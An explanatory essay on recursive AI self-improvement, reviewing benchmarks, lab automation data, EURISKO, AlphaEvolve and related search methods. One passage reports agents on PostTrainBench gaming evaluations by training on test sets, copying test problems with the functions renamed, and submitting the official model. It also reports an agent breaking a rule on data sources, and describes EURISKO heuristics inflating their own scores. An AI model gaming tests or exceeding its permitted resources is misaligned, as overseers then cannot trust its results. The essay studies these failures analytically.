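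These scores date from March 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. Scores had already more than doubled in about six months, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% for Opus 4.6. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing formats. They thought matching the official versions would probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or something new.

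In one run, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B's programming. It found a public set of coding examples, wrote a filter to remove test questions and started training on about 203,000 examples. This training needed almost 15 hours, but it timed out after nearly six. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file and scored 28.7%. With its remaining time, it trained on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. It recovered competently, but a short timing test at the start could have saved more than half of its time.

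All the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning, which they used as a second step. Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. The agents wrote as many as ten versions of a training script, but they mostly changed the data and settings rather than the method. They were following known methods, but not yet using all of them. Choosing the simplest method may have been sensible, since they had ten hours and one chip.

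Some agents cheated. Rank and colleagues had a language model look for violations, and it flagged 23 among the agents they added later, including 12 in 84 runs by Opus 4.6. MiniMax M2.5 trained a model on ten copies of the science test itself and left a comment in its code about overfitting to it. Opus 4.6 once copied test problems and renamed the functions in them. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model, so it submitted the official one. Flagged runs received the base model's score. If a chain of agents chose each successor by test score without guarding against cheating, it could easily promote models like these.

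Two and a half hours into a run, one agent noted that the rules forbade it from using OpenAI's models to write training data. After several more hours of failed training, it used them for this anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the agent's context window.

Researchers have since raised scores on PostTrainBench by giving agents more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several such systems, including AutoTrainess, which sets out steps for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and logging. This structure adds human-designed guidance. RSI-Dojo instead generates large numbers of post-training tasks for agents to practise on, so that developers can train the skill into the base model. If a model trained this way then trained its own successor, the process would be recursive and would still use only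 known methods.

### Inside the AI companies

The best evidence about larger models comes from the companies that build them, mainly Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI.

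These figures probably overstate the gain in productivity, as Anthropic itself says. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that when code takes little effort to produce, people generate a lot of it that isn't worth much, so the share AI writes is a poor guide to productivity. One Redwood writer guessed that engineers might not even double their productivity if AI wrote 90% of the code.

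Anthropic also tests every new model by asking it to make the same program, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. The comparison with people is more informative than the size of the speed-up, which depends on how inefficient the original code was. However, people chose the goal and the way to measure it in advance.

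Anthropic's most ambitious example is a research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project had a natural scale. The floor was the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score is the share of this gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

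Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings in a common forum. The comparison isn't quite even, since two people working ordinary hours would put in about 80 hours in a week. But the agents did much more than write code, as they also proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments.

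People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Some of what the agents found may work only in that setup, which is a risk with any method that selects ideas by score. Karpathy's plan to promote ideas from small models to large ones has the same risk.

A more direct measure of automation is how much of the whole job AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that AI companies publish this figure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories. Claude then rated how far AI had automated each category, from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (fully autonomous). The scale came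 from Epoch AI, a research group that had divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks.

By August, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, it was at least collaborating with people. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Claude also did the rating, so any bias in its judgement would affect all of these numbers.

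Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. In October 2026, TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still called another report "a rare look" at the companies' work on self-improving AI. OpenAI said in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers didn't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

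METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had inside access to Anthropic. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, AI was speeding up Anthropic's work mainly by helping researchers. It couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life".

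### Labour and direction

Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, explain that Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Someone still has to write the prompt, and the 26% could rise to 100% while people went on deciding which tasks were worth doing. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily show progress towards a company that needs no people.

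The companies' figures show that AI does much of the labour, but we can learn little from them about whether it needs direction. A building firm could replace all of its bricklayers with robots and still need just as many architects. Anthropic found a similar split in how people use its coding agent. In an average session, people make about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

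However, agents are taking over some of the direction that people have provided. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* listed three things that AI systems still needed people for: setting goals, designing experiments and deciding which changes counted as progress. In Anthropic's supervision project, agents took over designing the experiments, while people still set the goals and decided what counted as progress.

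Following known methods may also take less direction than original research, because papers and manuals already explain how to run a standard training process and what to do when it goes wrong. An agent following them doesn't have to decide which scientific questions matter, but it still has to choose whether to spend its computing power on a larger run, better data or more reinforcement learning, and a mistake could waste months. PostTrainBench doesn't test such decisions well, because a failed run there costs only about $30 in computing.

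### Improvement without a self-improving agent

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that recursive improvement doesn't require any agent to improve itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he pictures AI development as a collection of specialised services. One might write code, another prepare data and a third test the results. Each produces tools that help to improve the others, so the technology as a whole improves recursively. General ability would belong to the collection, which could build a new service for each new kind of task.

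This describes the current evidence rather well. Karpathy's agent improved another model's training, PostTrainBench's agents train small models that never replace them, and Claude writes code that Anthropic uses to build the next Claude. Looking only for an agent that rewrites itself would miss most of what is happening. Karpathy similarly wants autoresearch to imitate a community of researchers rather than a single PhD student.

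Drexler's view makes the second requirement easier to meet, since no single agent has to master the entire process. But something still has to divide up the work, notice which service is missing and decide what the collection of services is for. People do this in today's companies, and Drexler thought they could keep doing it without slowing the process much. His view therefore gives us good reason to think that AI could reach general intelligence by recursive improvement, but not that it would do so without guidance.

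### Are the known methods enough?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But this forecast concerns the second requirement. A model could fully train its successor even if both fell well short of AGI.

The optimistic case on the first requirement is that most progress in AI doesn't come from brilliant ideas. Anthropic points out that breakthroughs like the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents now do this kind of work well. Every ability Anthropic can measure has kept improving, including some that once seemed hard to define, such as code quality. Judgement about research might be the next ability to improve.

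This argument may fail if the incremental work depends on the rare ideas. A new design makes many smaller improvements possible, but these may run out before anyone finds the next design. Agents would then use up the improvements faster than people do, without getting any further. Anthropic concedes that steady growth can turn out to be an S-curve, which looks the same until it flattens, and that further progress might then require replacing the Transformer. It thinks this is unlikely, but calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods could give a model the judgement it lacks.

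Some sceptics think that a more basic piece is missing. *Scientific American* describes one candidate as the flexible reasoning that lets people apply what they learn in one field to another. It also reports that some researchers don't think anyone yet understands intelligence well enough to build it. This objection is hard to assess because it includes no test for whether a system has the missing piece.

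A more specific objection concerns continual learning. A person in a new job improves over months, while a deployed model's weights usually stay the same. An agent that can't build up experience would struggle to match capable people in most professions, even if it performed well at first.

There are known methods that might be enough here. An agent can keep notes, and it can regularly fine-tune its model on what it has learned. The difficulty with fine-tuning is that training a network on new material can damage what it already knows, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Even slight damage adds up. If each nightly update cost the model 0.1% of its other skills, then after a year it would retain

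$$0.999^{365} \approx 69\%$$

of them. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old training data with the new, but this makes every update more expensive.

Continual learning may therefore be an engineering problem. If so, agents could make progress on it by the same trial and error that autoresearch uses, though the trials would be slow, since a method that looks harmless after a week may do serious damage over a year. Or perhaps no combination of notes, fine-tuning and old data works well enough. Agents could then carry out every known method perfectly and still fall short of AGI, unless they or someone else found a better way for a network to learn.

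## Can agents discover methods of improvement that people have not found?

If the known methods aren't enough, agents will have to find better ones. How hard that is depends on how new the methods need to be, so it is useful to distinguish three degrees of novelty:

- A new setting is a better value for something that a known method leaves open, such as how far each training step moves a network's weights.
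- A new combination joins known parts in a way that nobody has tried.
- A new principle is an idea that isn't a rearrangement of known parts. Backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error, was once a new principle.

Whether a method is a principle or a combination of existing parts depends on what counts as a part. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from calculus, and if basic instructions count as parts, every program is a combination. Here, the parts are the methods and concepts that researchers in the field already use.

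By this standard, the rewrites that Srikanth and colleagues' AIDE² accepted were at most new combinations, and the formula that hyperagents arrived at dates from 2002. They can still be useful, since a new setting that halves the cost of training is worth more than a new principle that improves nothing. But if networks lack something basic, such as a way to keep learning without forgetting, better settings probably won't supply it.

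### A program that changed its own rules of thumb

In 1976, Douglas Lenat finished AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Starting from simple ideas about sets, AM arrived at numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. Then it stopped producing good ideas, apparently because it couldn't invent heuristics suited to the new fields it had reached. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, explored and changed its heuristics too.

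*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program of the same name that stored each heuristic as a record with named fields for its conditions, actions and worth, which was scored on a scale up to 1,000. One heuristic was to try generalising anything that had succeeded many times. EURISKO applied this to another heuristic by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version was no better, so EURISKO deleted it and added a rule against making that kind of change. This is recursion in the strict sense, because the new rule affected how the program made later rules.

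EURISKO is best known for winning a war game. In 1981 it designed a fleet for a national tournament in which each player had a trillion credits to spend and more than a hundred pages of rules. Most players brought about 20 huge ships, but EURISKO brought 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. It won. The organisers then changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with ships that were mostly fast and had no armour.

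EURISKO's discoveries were mostly loopholes in the game's rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was enough to keep fighting. The crew size was a new setting, and the fleet as a whole was a new combination. EURISKO also found a more general heuristic, that the best design is usually nearly but not quite extreme. This helped it with the 1982 rules and is useful in a badly balanced game, but it is hardly a new principle of naval warfare.

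Lenat also helped a great deal. About every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. Ren and colleagues' survey repeats Schmidhuber's 1987 objection that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user acting as the evaluator. The program's own evaluations were easy to exploit. One heuristic reached almost the maximum worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually had to put some code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

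Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, trace the difficulty to how the programs represented ideas. AM defined each mathematical concept by a short piece of code in Lisp, a language closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code could produce another sensible concept, such as turning "set of sets" into "list of lists". Heuristics needed much longer code, often over a page, and a small change usually broke them. Lenat therefore divided each heuristic among dozens of fields. This cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful heuristics. But new subjects needed new kinds of field, and EURISKO still found no powerful new heuristics in mathematics.

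Haase (1987) also argues in *Discovery Systems* that a program can keep discovering things only if it can use each discovery to make the next. AM discovered the concept of number by replacing every item in a list with the same mark, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. But the rule behind this step couldn't analyse the objects it had produced, so AM used it only once.

These explanations are plausible, but they rest on few experiments. Lenat admits that his argument is circular, because he drew his criteria from the same runs they are supposed to explain. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody did follow-up studies of why it worked and why it stopped.

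Language models partly remove EURISKO's main obstacle, because a model trained on a lot of code can predict fairly well which changes make sense. It doesn't need to swap ANDs and ORs at random or have ideas cut into three-line pieces. It may still need a person to review the results, as Lenat did every morning.

### Searching for learning algorithms

Another approach is to search directly for better ways to train networks. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started with empty programs and a set of basic mathematical operations. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from the right answers. The system repeatedly picked a few programs at random, copied the best one with a small random change, and removed the oldest program in the population.

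The search found linear models, then small neural networks trained by backpropagation, and then refinements such as averaging the weights over time, all of which researchers had already discovered. The experiment therefore shows that blind search can rediscover methods people already know, but not that it can find new ones. The search also took an enormous number of trials, even on very small tasks such as telling two kinds of tiny image apart. Most random programs learn nothing, and testing each one on a large network would be infeasible.

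*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) begins with something that already works. The researchers gave the search AdamW, a standard rule for updating weights, and let it evolve from there. They then simplified the program it found, and called the result Lion. If $g_t$ is the gradient for one weight $\theta$ at step $t$, and $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients, then Lion computes

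$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\left(\mathrm{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

The $\lambda$ term shrinks the weight slightly. The rest of the update depends only on the sign of $c_t$. Suppose the running average is 0.02, the new gradient is −0.1 and $\beta_1$ is 0.9. Then $c_t$ is 0.008, and the weight goes down by $\eta$, the same amount as if $c_t$ were 8.

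The Lion optimizer saves memory by storing one running number per weight where AdamW stores two. It cut the computing needed to pretrain one image model by up to a factor of five, and on language models it performed about as well as Adam or somewhat better. Researchers already knew about running averages and about updates that use only the sign. Lion combines them in a new way, using one average to take the step and a different one to keep track of past gradients, and people cleaned up the final version.

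Reinforcement learning provides the best candidate for a new principle. Most of its algorithms rely on value functions, which estimate how much reward an agent will collect in the future. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a machine could find an alternative to such basic concepts. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used two levels of learning. At the lower level, many agents play video games. Each agent outputs an action and some extra predictions whose meaning nobody specifies. The learning rule is a separate network that uses what happened in the game to compute what the agent's outputs should have been. At the upper level, the system adjusts this network so that agents that learn from it earn more reward.

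Oh and colleagues then froze the rule and used it to train new agents on 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the middle half of the results averaged 13.86, which beat the rules that people had designed. The rule also worked on games that were not used to discover it, and a version discovered on a wider range of games performed even better.

The extra predictions had come to pick out events that were about to happen, such as large rewards and moments when the agent would be unsure what to do. Nobody had told the system that these were worth predicting. People did supply the two-level design, the method for adjusting the rule, a conventional estimate of value to assist it, and the games with their scores. But the rule is more than a new combination of parts that researchers had already named. It is hard to be sure that the rule is a new principle,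 because it consists of a network's weights and nobody can fully state the idea in it. A self-improving agent could use the idea without needing to state it.

These systems show that automatic search can find better ways to learn, and an agent could use such search as a tool. However, none of them improved the search that produced its discoveries.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, replaces random changes with a language model's suggestions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process:

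1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with some other programs for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The scoring function runs the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

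AlphaEvolve gets most of its ideas from a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and occasional better ones from the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro. A full test can take around 100 hours of computing, so the system can run easy tests first and drop the programs that fail. If a quick test takes one hour and 5% of programs pass, the average computing time per program is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 hours. Better suggestions also reduce the number of samples needed. An earlier system, FunSearch, needed millions from its language model, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

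The team tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and improved on it for about 20%. Its most famous result concerns multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications by the school method. Volker Strassen's method from 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48, for matrices of complex numbers. The saving looks tiny, but one can build large matrices out of small ones, and then the number of multiplications for an $n \times n$ matrix grows as

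$$n^{\log_4 48} \approx n^{2.79} \quad\text{instead of}\quad n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}$$

AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by evolving a program that searched for such methods using gradient descent. Over 15 edits, it changed the program's optimiser, starting weights, loss function and settings, which is close to what a researcher does when improving a training procedure. Judging by the list of changes, the program combined techniques in a new way, and the method it found was new mathematics.

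AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. Much of that training time is spent multiplying matrices, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide one of these multiplications into blocks. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this made that piece of code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The code therefore took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved about 5%. Here an AI system helped to build its successor, but the improvement was a new setting that lowers the cost of training the next model without making it smarter. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and it sped up a standard piece of Transformer code by up to 32.5%.

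All of this depends on an automatic score. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks needing experiments by hand are out of scope. The person who writes the scoring function also contributes more than it might seem, because evolution will exploit any mistake in it. If a function for packing circles tolerates overlaps of a millionth, the best-scoring packings will probably overlap by a millionth. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), too, the user typically supplies the evaluator.

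In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, but not AlphaEvolve itself. They sorted the edits into nine types, which often overlapped, and found that changes to numerical settings were the most common. Edits to a program's basic structure were rarer, but the odds that they would improve its score were about 1.5 times as high. About 30% of the added lines of code were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

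The researchers also took programs from partway through the runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numbers, using a standard method and 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. One run had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. So on these problems, the language model's later work was mostly an inefficient way to find new settings. The runs were short, and a longer one can accumulate changes in structure, as AlphaEvolve's matrix search did. But we can't tell from a rising score alone how novel the changes behind it were.

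### Search without a target

Evolution produced human intelligence without anyone setting it a score to maximise, and some researchers want to imitate that. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune writes that people usually try to build general AI by discovering the components of intelligence one by one and then somehow fitting them together. He proposes instead an "AI-generating algorithm" that would produce general AI by itself. It would search for network designs and learning algorithms and generate its own training environments, and these three processes would help each other. Clune argues that in machine learning, learned solutions have usually replaced hand-designed ones once enough computing power was available.

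AutoML-Zero and the discovered reinforcement-learning rule belong to the search for learning algorithms. The environments are the hardest part, because they have to keep offering something worth learning. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define what that would mean. An observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, which could be programs, theorems or games. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number $T$ after studying the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

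- Novelty: whatever $t$ and $T$ are, there is a later artifact $T'$ with $\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$.
- Learnability: studying more artifacts helps, so $\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T)$ whenever $t < t' < T$.

Static on a screen fails the learnability condition, and a program that prints the counting numbers fails the novelty condition once the observer has seen the pattern. A Go program that improves through self-play can satisfy both conditions for a human observer, who finds its later games surprising but can learn from studying them.

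The definition doesn't require the artifacts to be useful. A system could keep inventing richer board games and never produce a better learning algorithm. Hughes and colleagues rely on the observer to address this, since people can decide which novelties interest them, but that would reintroduce human guidance.

Rewarding progress toward a goal can keep a search from reaching it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. Evolution solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs when they rewarded robots for ending up near the exit, and in 39 of 40 when they rewarded them only for ending up somewhere new. The route to the exit first led away from it, so selecting for closeness favored robots that got stuck in the dead ends and eliminated those that had started on the right path.

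An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's preserves intermediate results, known as stepping stones. Suppose a better training method needs two changes, each found in about one of every 100 proposals, and the first lowers performance until the second is added. A search that keeps only the best program must find both in the same proposal, which takes about 10,000 proposals. A search with an archive finds the first change in about 100 proposals and keeps it. If the archive holds 20 programs and the search is equally likely to pick any of them, finding the second change takes about 2,000 more proposals.

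But if the archive holds 1,000 programs, the second change takes about 100,000 proposals, and keeping only the best program would have been faster. An archive helps only if there is a way to tell which failures are promising. Novelty was enough in the maze because there were only so many places to go. When Lehman and Stanley opened one of the outer walls, most runs failed because there was unlimited new ground outside. The space of possible programs is also unbounded.

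In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, and most of the work went into dead-end branches. Today's systems keep archives of earlier programs, but they seldom build long sequences of edits from them.

### Which experiments are worth running?

Researchers call the ability to recognise a promising idea before testing it "research taste". *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, an early-stage project, points out that there are many tests of engineering skill in AI research but few of skill at choosing experiments.

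Expert ratings of a model's ideas can be badly wrong. In a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, researchers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 experts carry out the ideas. Each received a random idea from either a person or the model, spent over 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas had come from scored the papers. Scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. The model is now old, but ratings can still mislead, since an idea can sound new simply because it doesn't work and nobody has bothered to try it.

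Anthropic's TASTE benchmark also relies on expert ratings. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers prefer. Researchers themselves agree with the answers about 77% of the time, and the models did worse. According to a reply in an online discussion of *TASTE*, the researchers had been able to discuss and revise their judgements while the models had not, and the researchers had agreed no better than chance before doing so. Even a perfect version of this test could not identify a model with better taste than the researchers, because the model would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

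The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major AI conference. One scored high enough for acceptance before the team withdrew it as planned. This was an impressive demonstration of automation, but workshops accept most of what they receive, and people had chosen which papers to submit. The successful paper tested a new way of encouraging networks to combine what they learn and reported that it hadn't helped.

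*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured the results of a model's work on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, but a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to attempt the problems. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best expert attempt on each problem, so it would need about 43 hours of computing where that attempt needed 100.

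This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, growing roughly tenfold in ten months, which implies that models started about a quarter as efficient as the best experts. Claims that models lack research taste can therefore go out of date quickly.

TasteVal is strong evidence that models can now choose experiments well when given a problem. But it covers only eight problems, and people chose both the problems and the measure of success. A model could also do well by applying known ideas in a sensible order, without finding any new principle. Choosing experiments efficiently still helps agents look for new methods, because they can try more ideas for the same money.

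### From proofs to training runs

Mathematics provides much stronger evidence that AI can make discoveries. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the proof also settles other central conjectures in analysis. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

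After these results, it is no longer plausible that language models can only repeat what people already know. The proofs contain, at least, combinations of ideas that generations of excellent mathematicians had missed. They are weaker evidence that agents can make discoveries without human guidance, because people had chosen both problems long ago and, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

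Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually well. The first version of the Riemann proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No person could read it all, but the Lean community certified it the next day. A model can therefore try a huge number of bad ideas, because wrong proofs are easy to reject and any correct proof it finds remains valid.

Testing a new way to train networks is much less tidy. Suppose a benchmark score varies between identical training runs with a standard deviation of one point, and a new method adds half a point. With $n$ runs of each method, the uncertainty in the difference is

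$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Reducing the standard error to 0.25, half the gain, takes 32 runs of each method, or 64 in total. Testing one idea therefore costs $1,920 at $30 a run, or $64 million at $1 million a run, and the idea may well turn out to be useless.

Karpathy suggests testing ideas on small models first, but Lenat noticed a problem with this kind of shortcut. He wrote that a discovery program experimenting in a simulator of Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but never Einstein's. Small models differ from such simulators because they are real networks, and results on them often carry over to larger ones. But a method that helps only in large models would look like a failure in every small test, so the search would discard it even if it could lead to further discoveries. This seems more likely to happen to a new principle than to a new setting.

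However, easy checking doesn't fully explain the proofs. AlphaEvolve can improve a solution gradually because a slightly better program gets a slightly better score. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no such score. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it brings the proof closer to completion. Someone or something had to judge which approaches were promising, and by Alpöge's account Claude did a good deal of this by the end. If that judgement carries over to AI research, as TasteVal suggests some of it does, agents will need fewer experiments than blind search would.

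Agents will probably make their first important discoveries in the parts of AI research where, as in mathematics, results are easier to check. A program can check in seconds whether a faster piece of matrix code gives the right answer, and time it. New optimisers like Lion are harder to test, but their benefits can appear on fairly small networks. A replacement for the Transformer would be among the hardest ideas to test, because an agent with the right idea might be unable to tell it apart from many wrong ones without training a large model on each.

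## Does getting better at measurable tasks make an agent general?

Nearly all the systems described so far improve at tasks that a program can score. An agent that kept improving at such tasks could lead to general intelligence in two ways. Its skills could broaden, so that practice at programming also made it better at, say, planning a budget. Or it could remain a specialist in AI research and build a successor that is general.

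### A specialist that builds a generalist

The successor idea is attractive because the agent would have to master only one profession, and one in which many results are easy to score. The argument goes:

1. An agent can become an expert AI researcher without being generally intelligent.
2. Building a general AI is a problem in AI research, so a good enough AI researcher can solve it.
3. The agent can recognise which of its candidate successors are more general.
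4. Therefore, an agent that is not general can build one that is.

AI research may not be a narrow skill. It involves reading, writing, budgeting and carrying out plans that take months, and an agent that did all of this as well as the best people might already be close to general. But that would barely weaken the conclusion, since AGI would then have come from the agent's own skills instead.

It is also plausible that expertise would be enough, provided the problem can be solved with the available data and computing power. Makers don't need the abilities of the things they make. For example, none of AlphaGo's programmers could have beaten the Go champion it beat. They did need to know whether the program was getting stronger, which was easy to measure because every game of Go has a winner.

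General ability can't be scored the way measurable tasks can, so the weak point of the argument is whether an agent can detect improvement in it. Suppose the agent trains ten candidates, tests them on mathematics, programming and puzzles, and keeps the one with the highest total score. That candidate may be no better than the other nine at settling a dispute between two departments. To find out, the agent would need a test of settling disputes and a way to mark it, but an agent that has little knowledge of disputes is poorly equipped to create either.

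The agent could get around this by using tests that people have written for law, medicine and other fields, though that brings back human guidance. It could also judge candidates by how well they predict text of every kind. Base models became broad in roughly this way. Developers trained them only to predict the next token, and the models learned translation, arithmetic and legal drafting without anyone having to test for each. A builder doesn't need to recognise every ability if one score rises with most of them. But a model that accurately predicts what people write about disputes may still be bad at settling them.

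Alternatively, the agent could measure how fast its candidates learn tasks they have never seen, which would test their ability to learn rather than a list of skills. But the agent would need a supply of unfamiliar tasks, and any it invents would differ from familiar ones only in ways it can think of.

All of these use a score as a stand-in for generality, but the harder an agent selects for the score, the less reliable the score becomes as a measure of generality.

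### How selection inflates a score

Suppose an agent proposes 20 changes to itself, none of which makes any difference. Every version would solve 50% of tasks in the long run. The agent tests each version on 100 tasks, so luck moves each score up or down by about five points (one standard error). The expected score of the best version is then

$$50 + 1.87 \times 5 \approx 59\%$$

where 1.87 is how many standard errors the highest of 20 random results lies above the average. The agent appears to have gained nine points, but on fresh tasks it would score 50% again. With 100 useless changes, the winner would score about 62.5%. Testing on four times as many tasks would halve the inflation.

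Now suppose one of the 20 changes raises the true score to 55%. It will get the highest measured score less than a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the agent adopts a useless change and builds on it.

This much is luck, and retesting the winner would expose it. A change can also suit the test tasks in a way that retesting won't reveal. If most of the 100 tasks involve dates, a note about date formats will raise the score every time but won't help with other kinds of task. Both problems are forms of overfitting, in which a change suits the particular data used for selection without improving the ability that data is meant to measure.

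### Selecting for changes that transfer

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tried to prevent this in agents that rewrite their own harnesses. The name stands for "regularized recursive self-improvement". In machine learning, regularization means limiting a model's freedom so that it can't fit its training data too closely. Here the agent may still edit any part of the harness, but the method limits how the search uses the scores. Each round goes as follows:

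1. The current agent attempts a fixed set of tasks, and a model summarises its failures.
2. A proposer writes new versions of the harness, using a record of every earlier edit and whether it helped. If progress has stalled, one proposal must try a part of the harness that no edit has touched.
3. A critic reads the changed code and rejects anything specific to the benchmark, such as task names or answers.
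4. The remaining versions attempt the same tasks, and a new version replaces the old one only if it passes tests of score and cost.
5. The proposer receives a list of components that have brought no recent gain, so that it can delete them.

The number of edits allowed in one version shrinks over time. In round $t$ of $T$ it is

$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max}-b_{\min})\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

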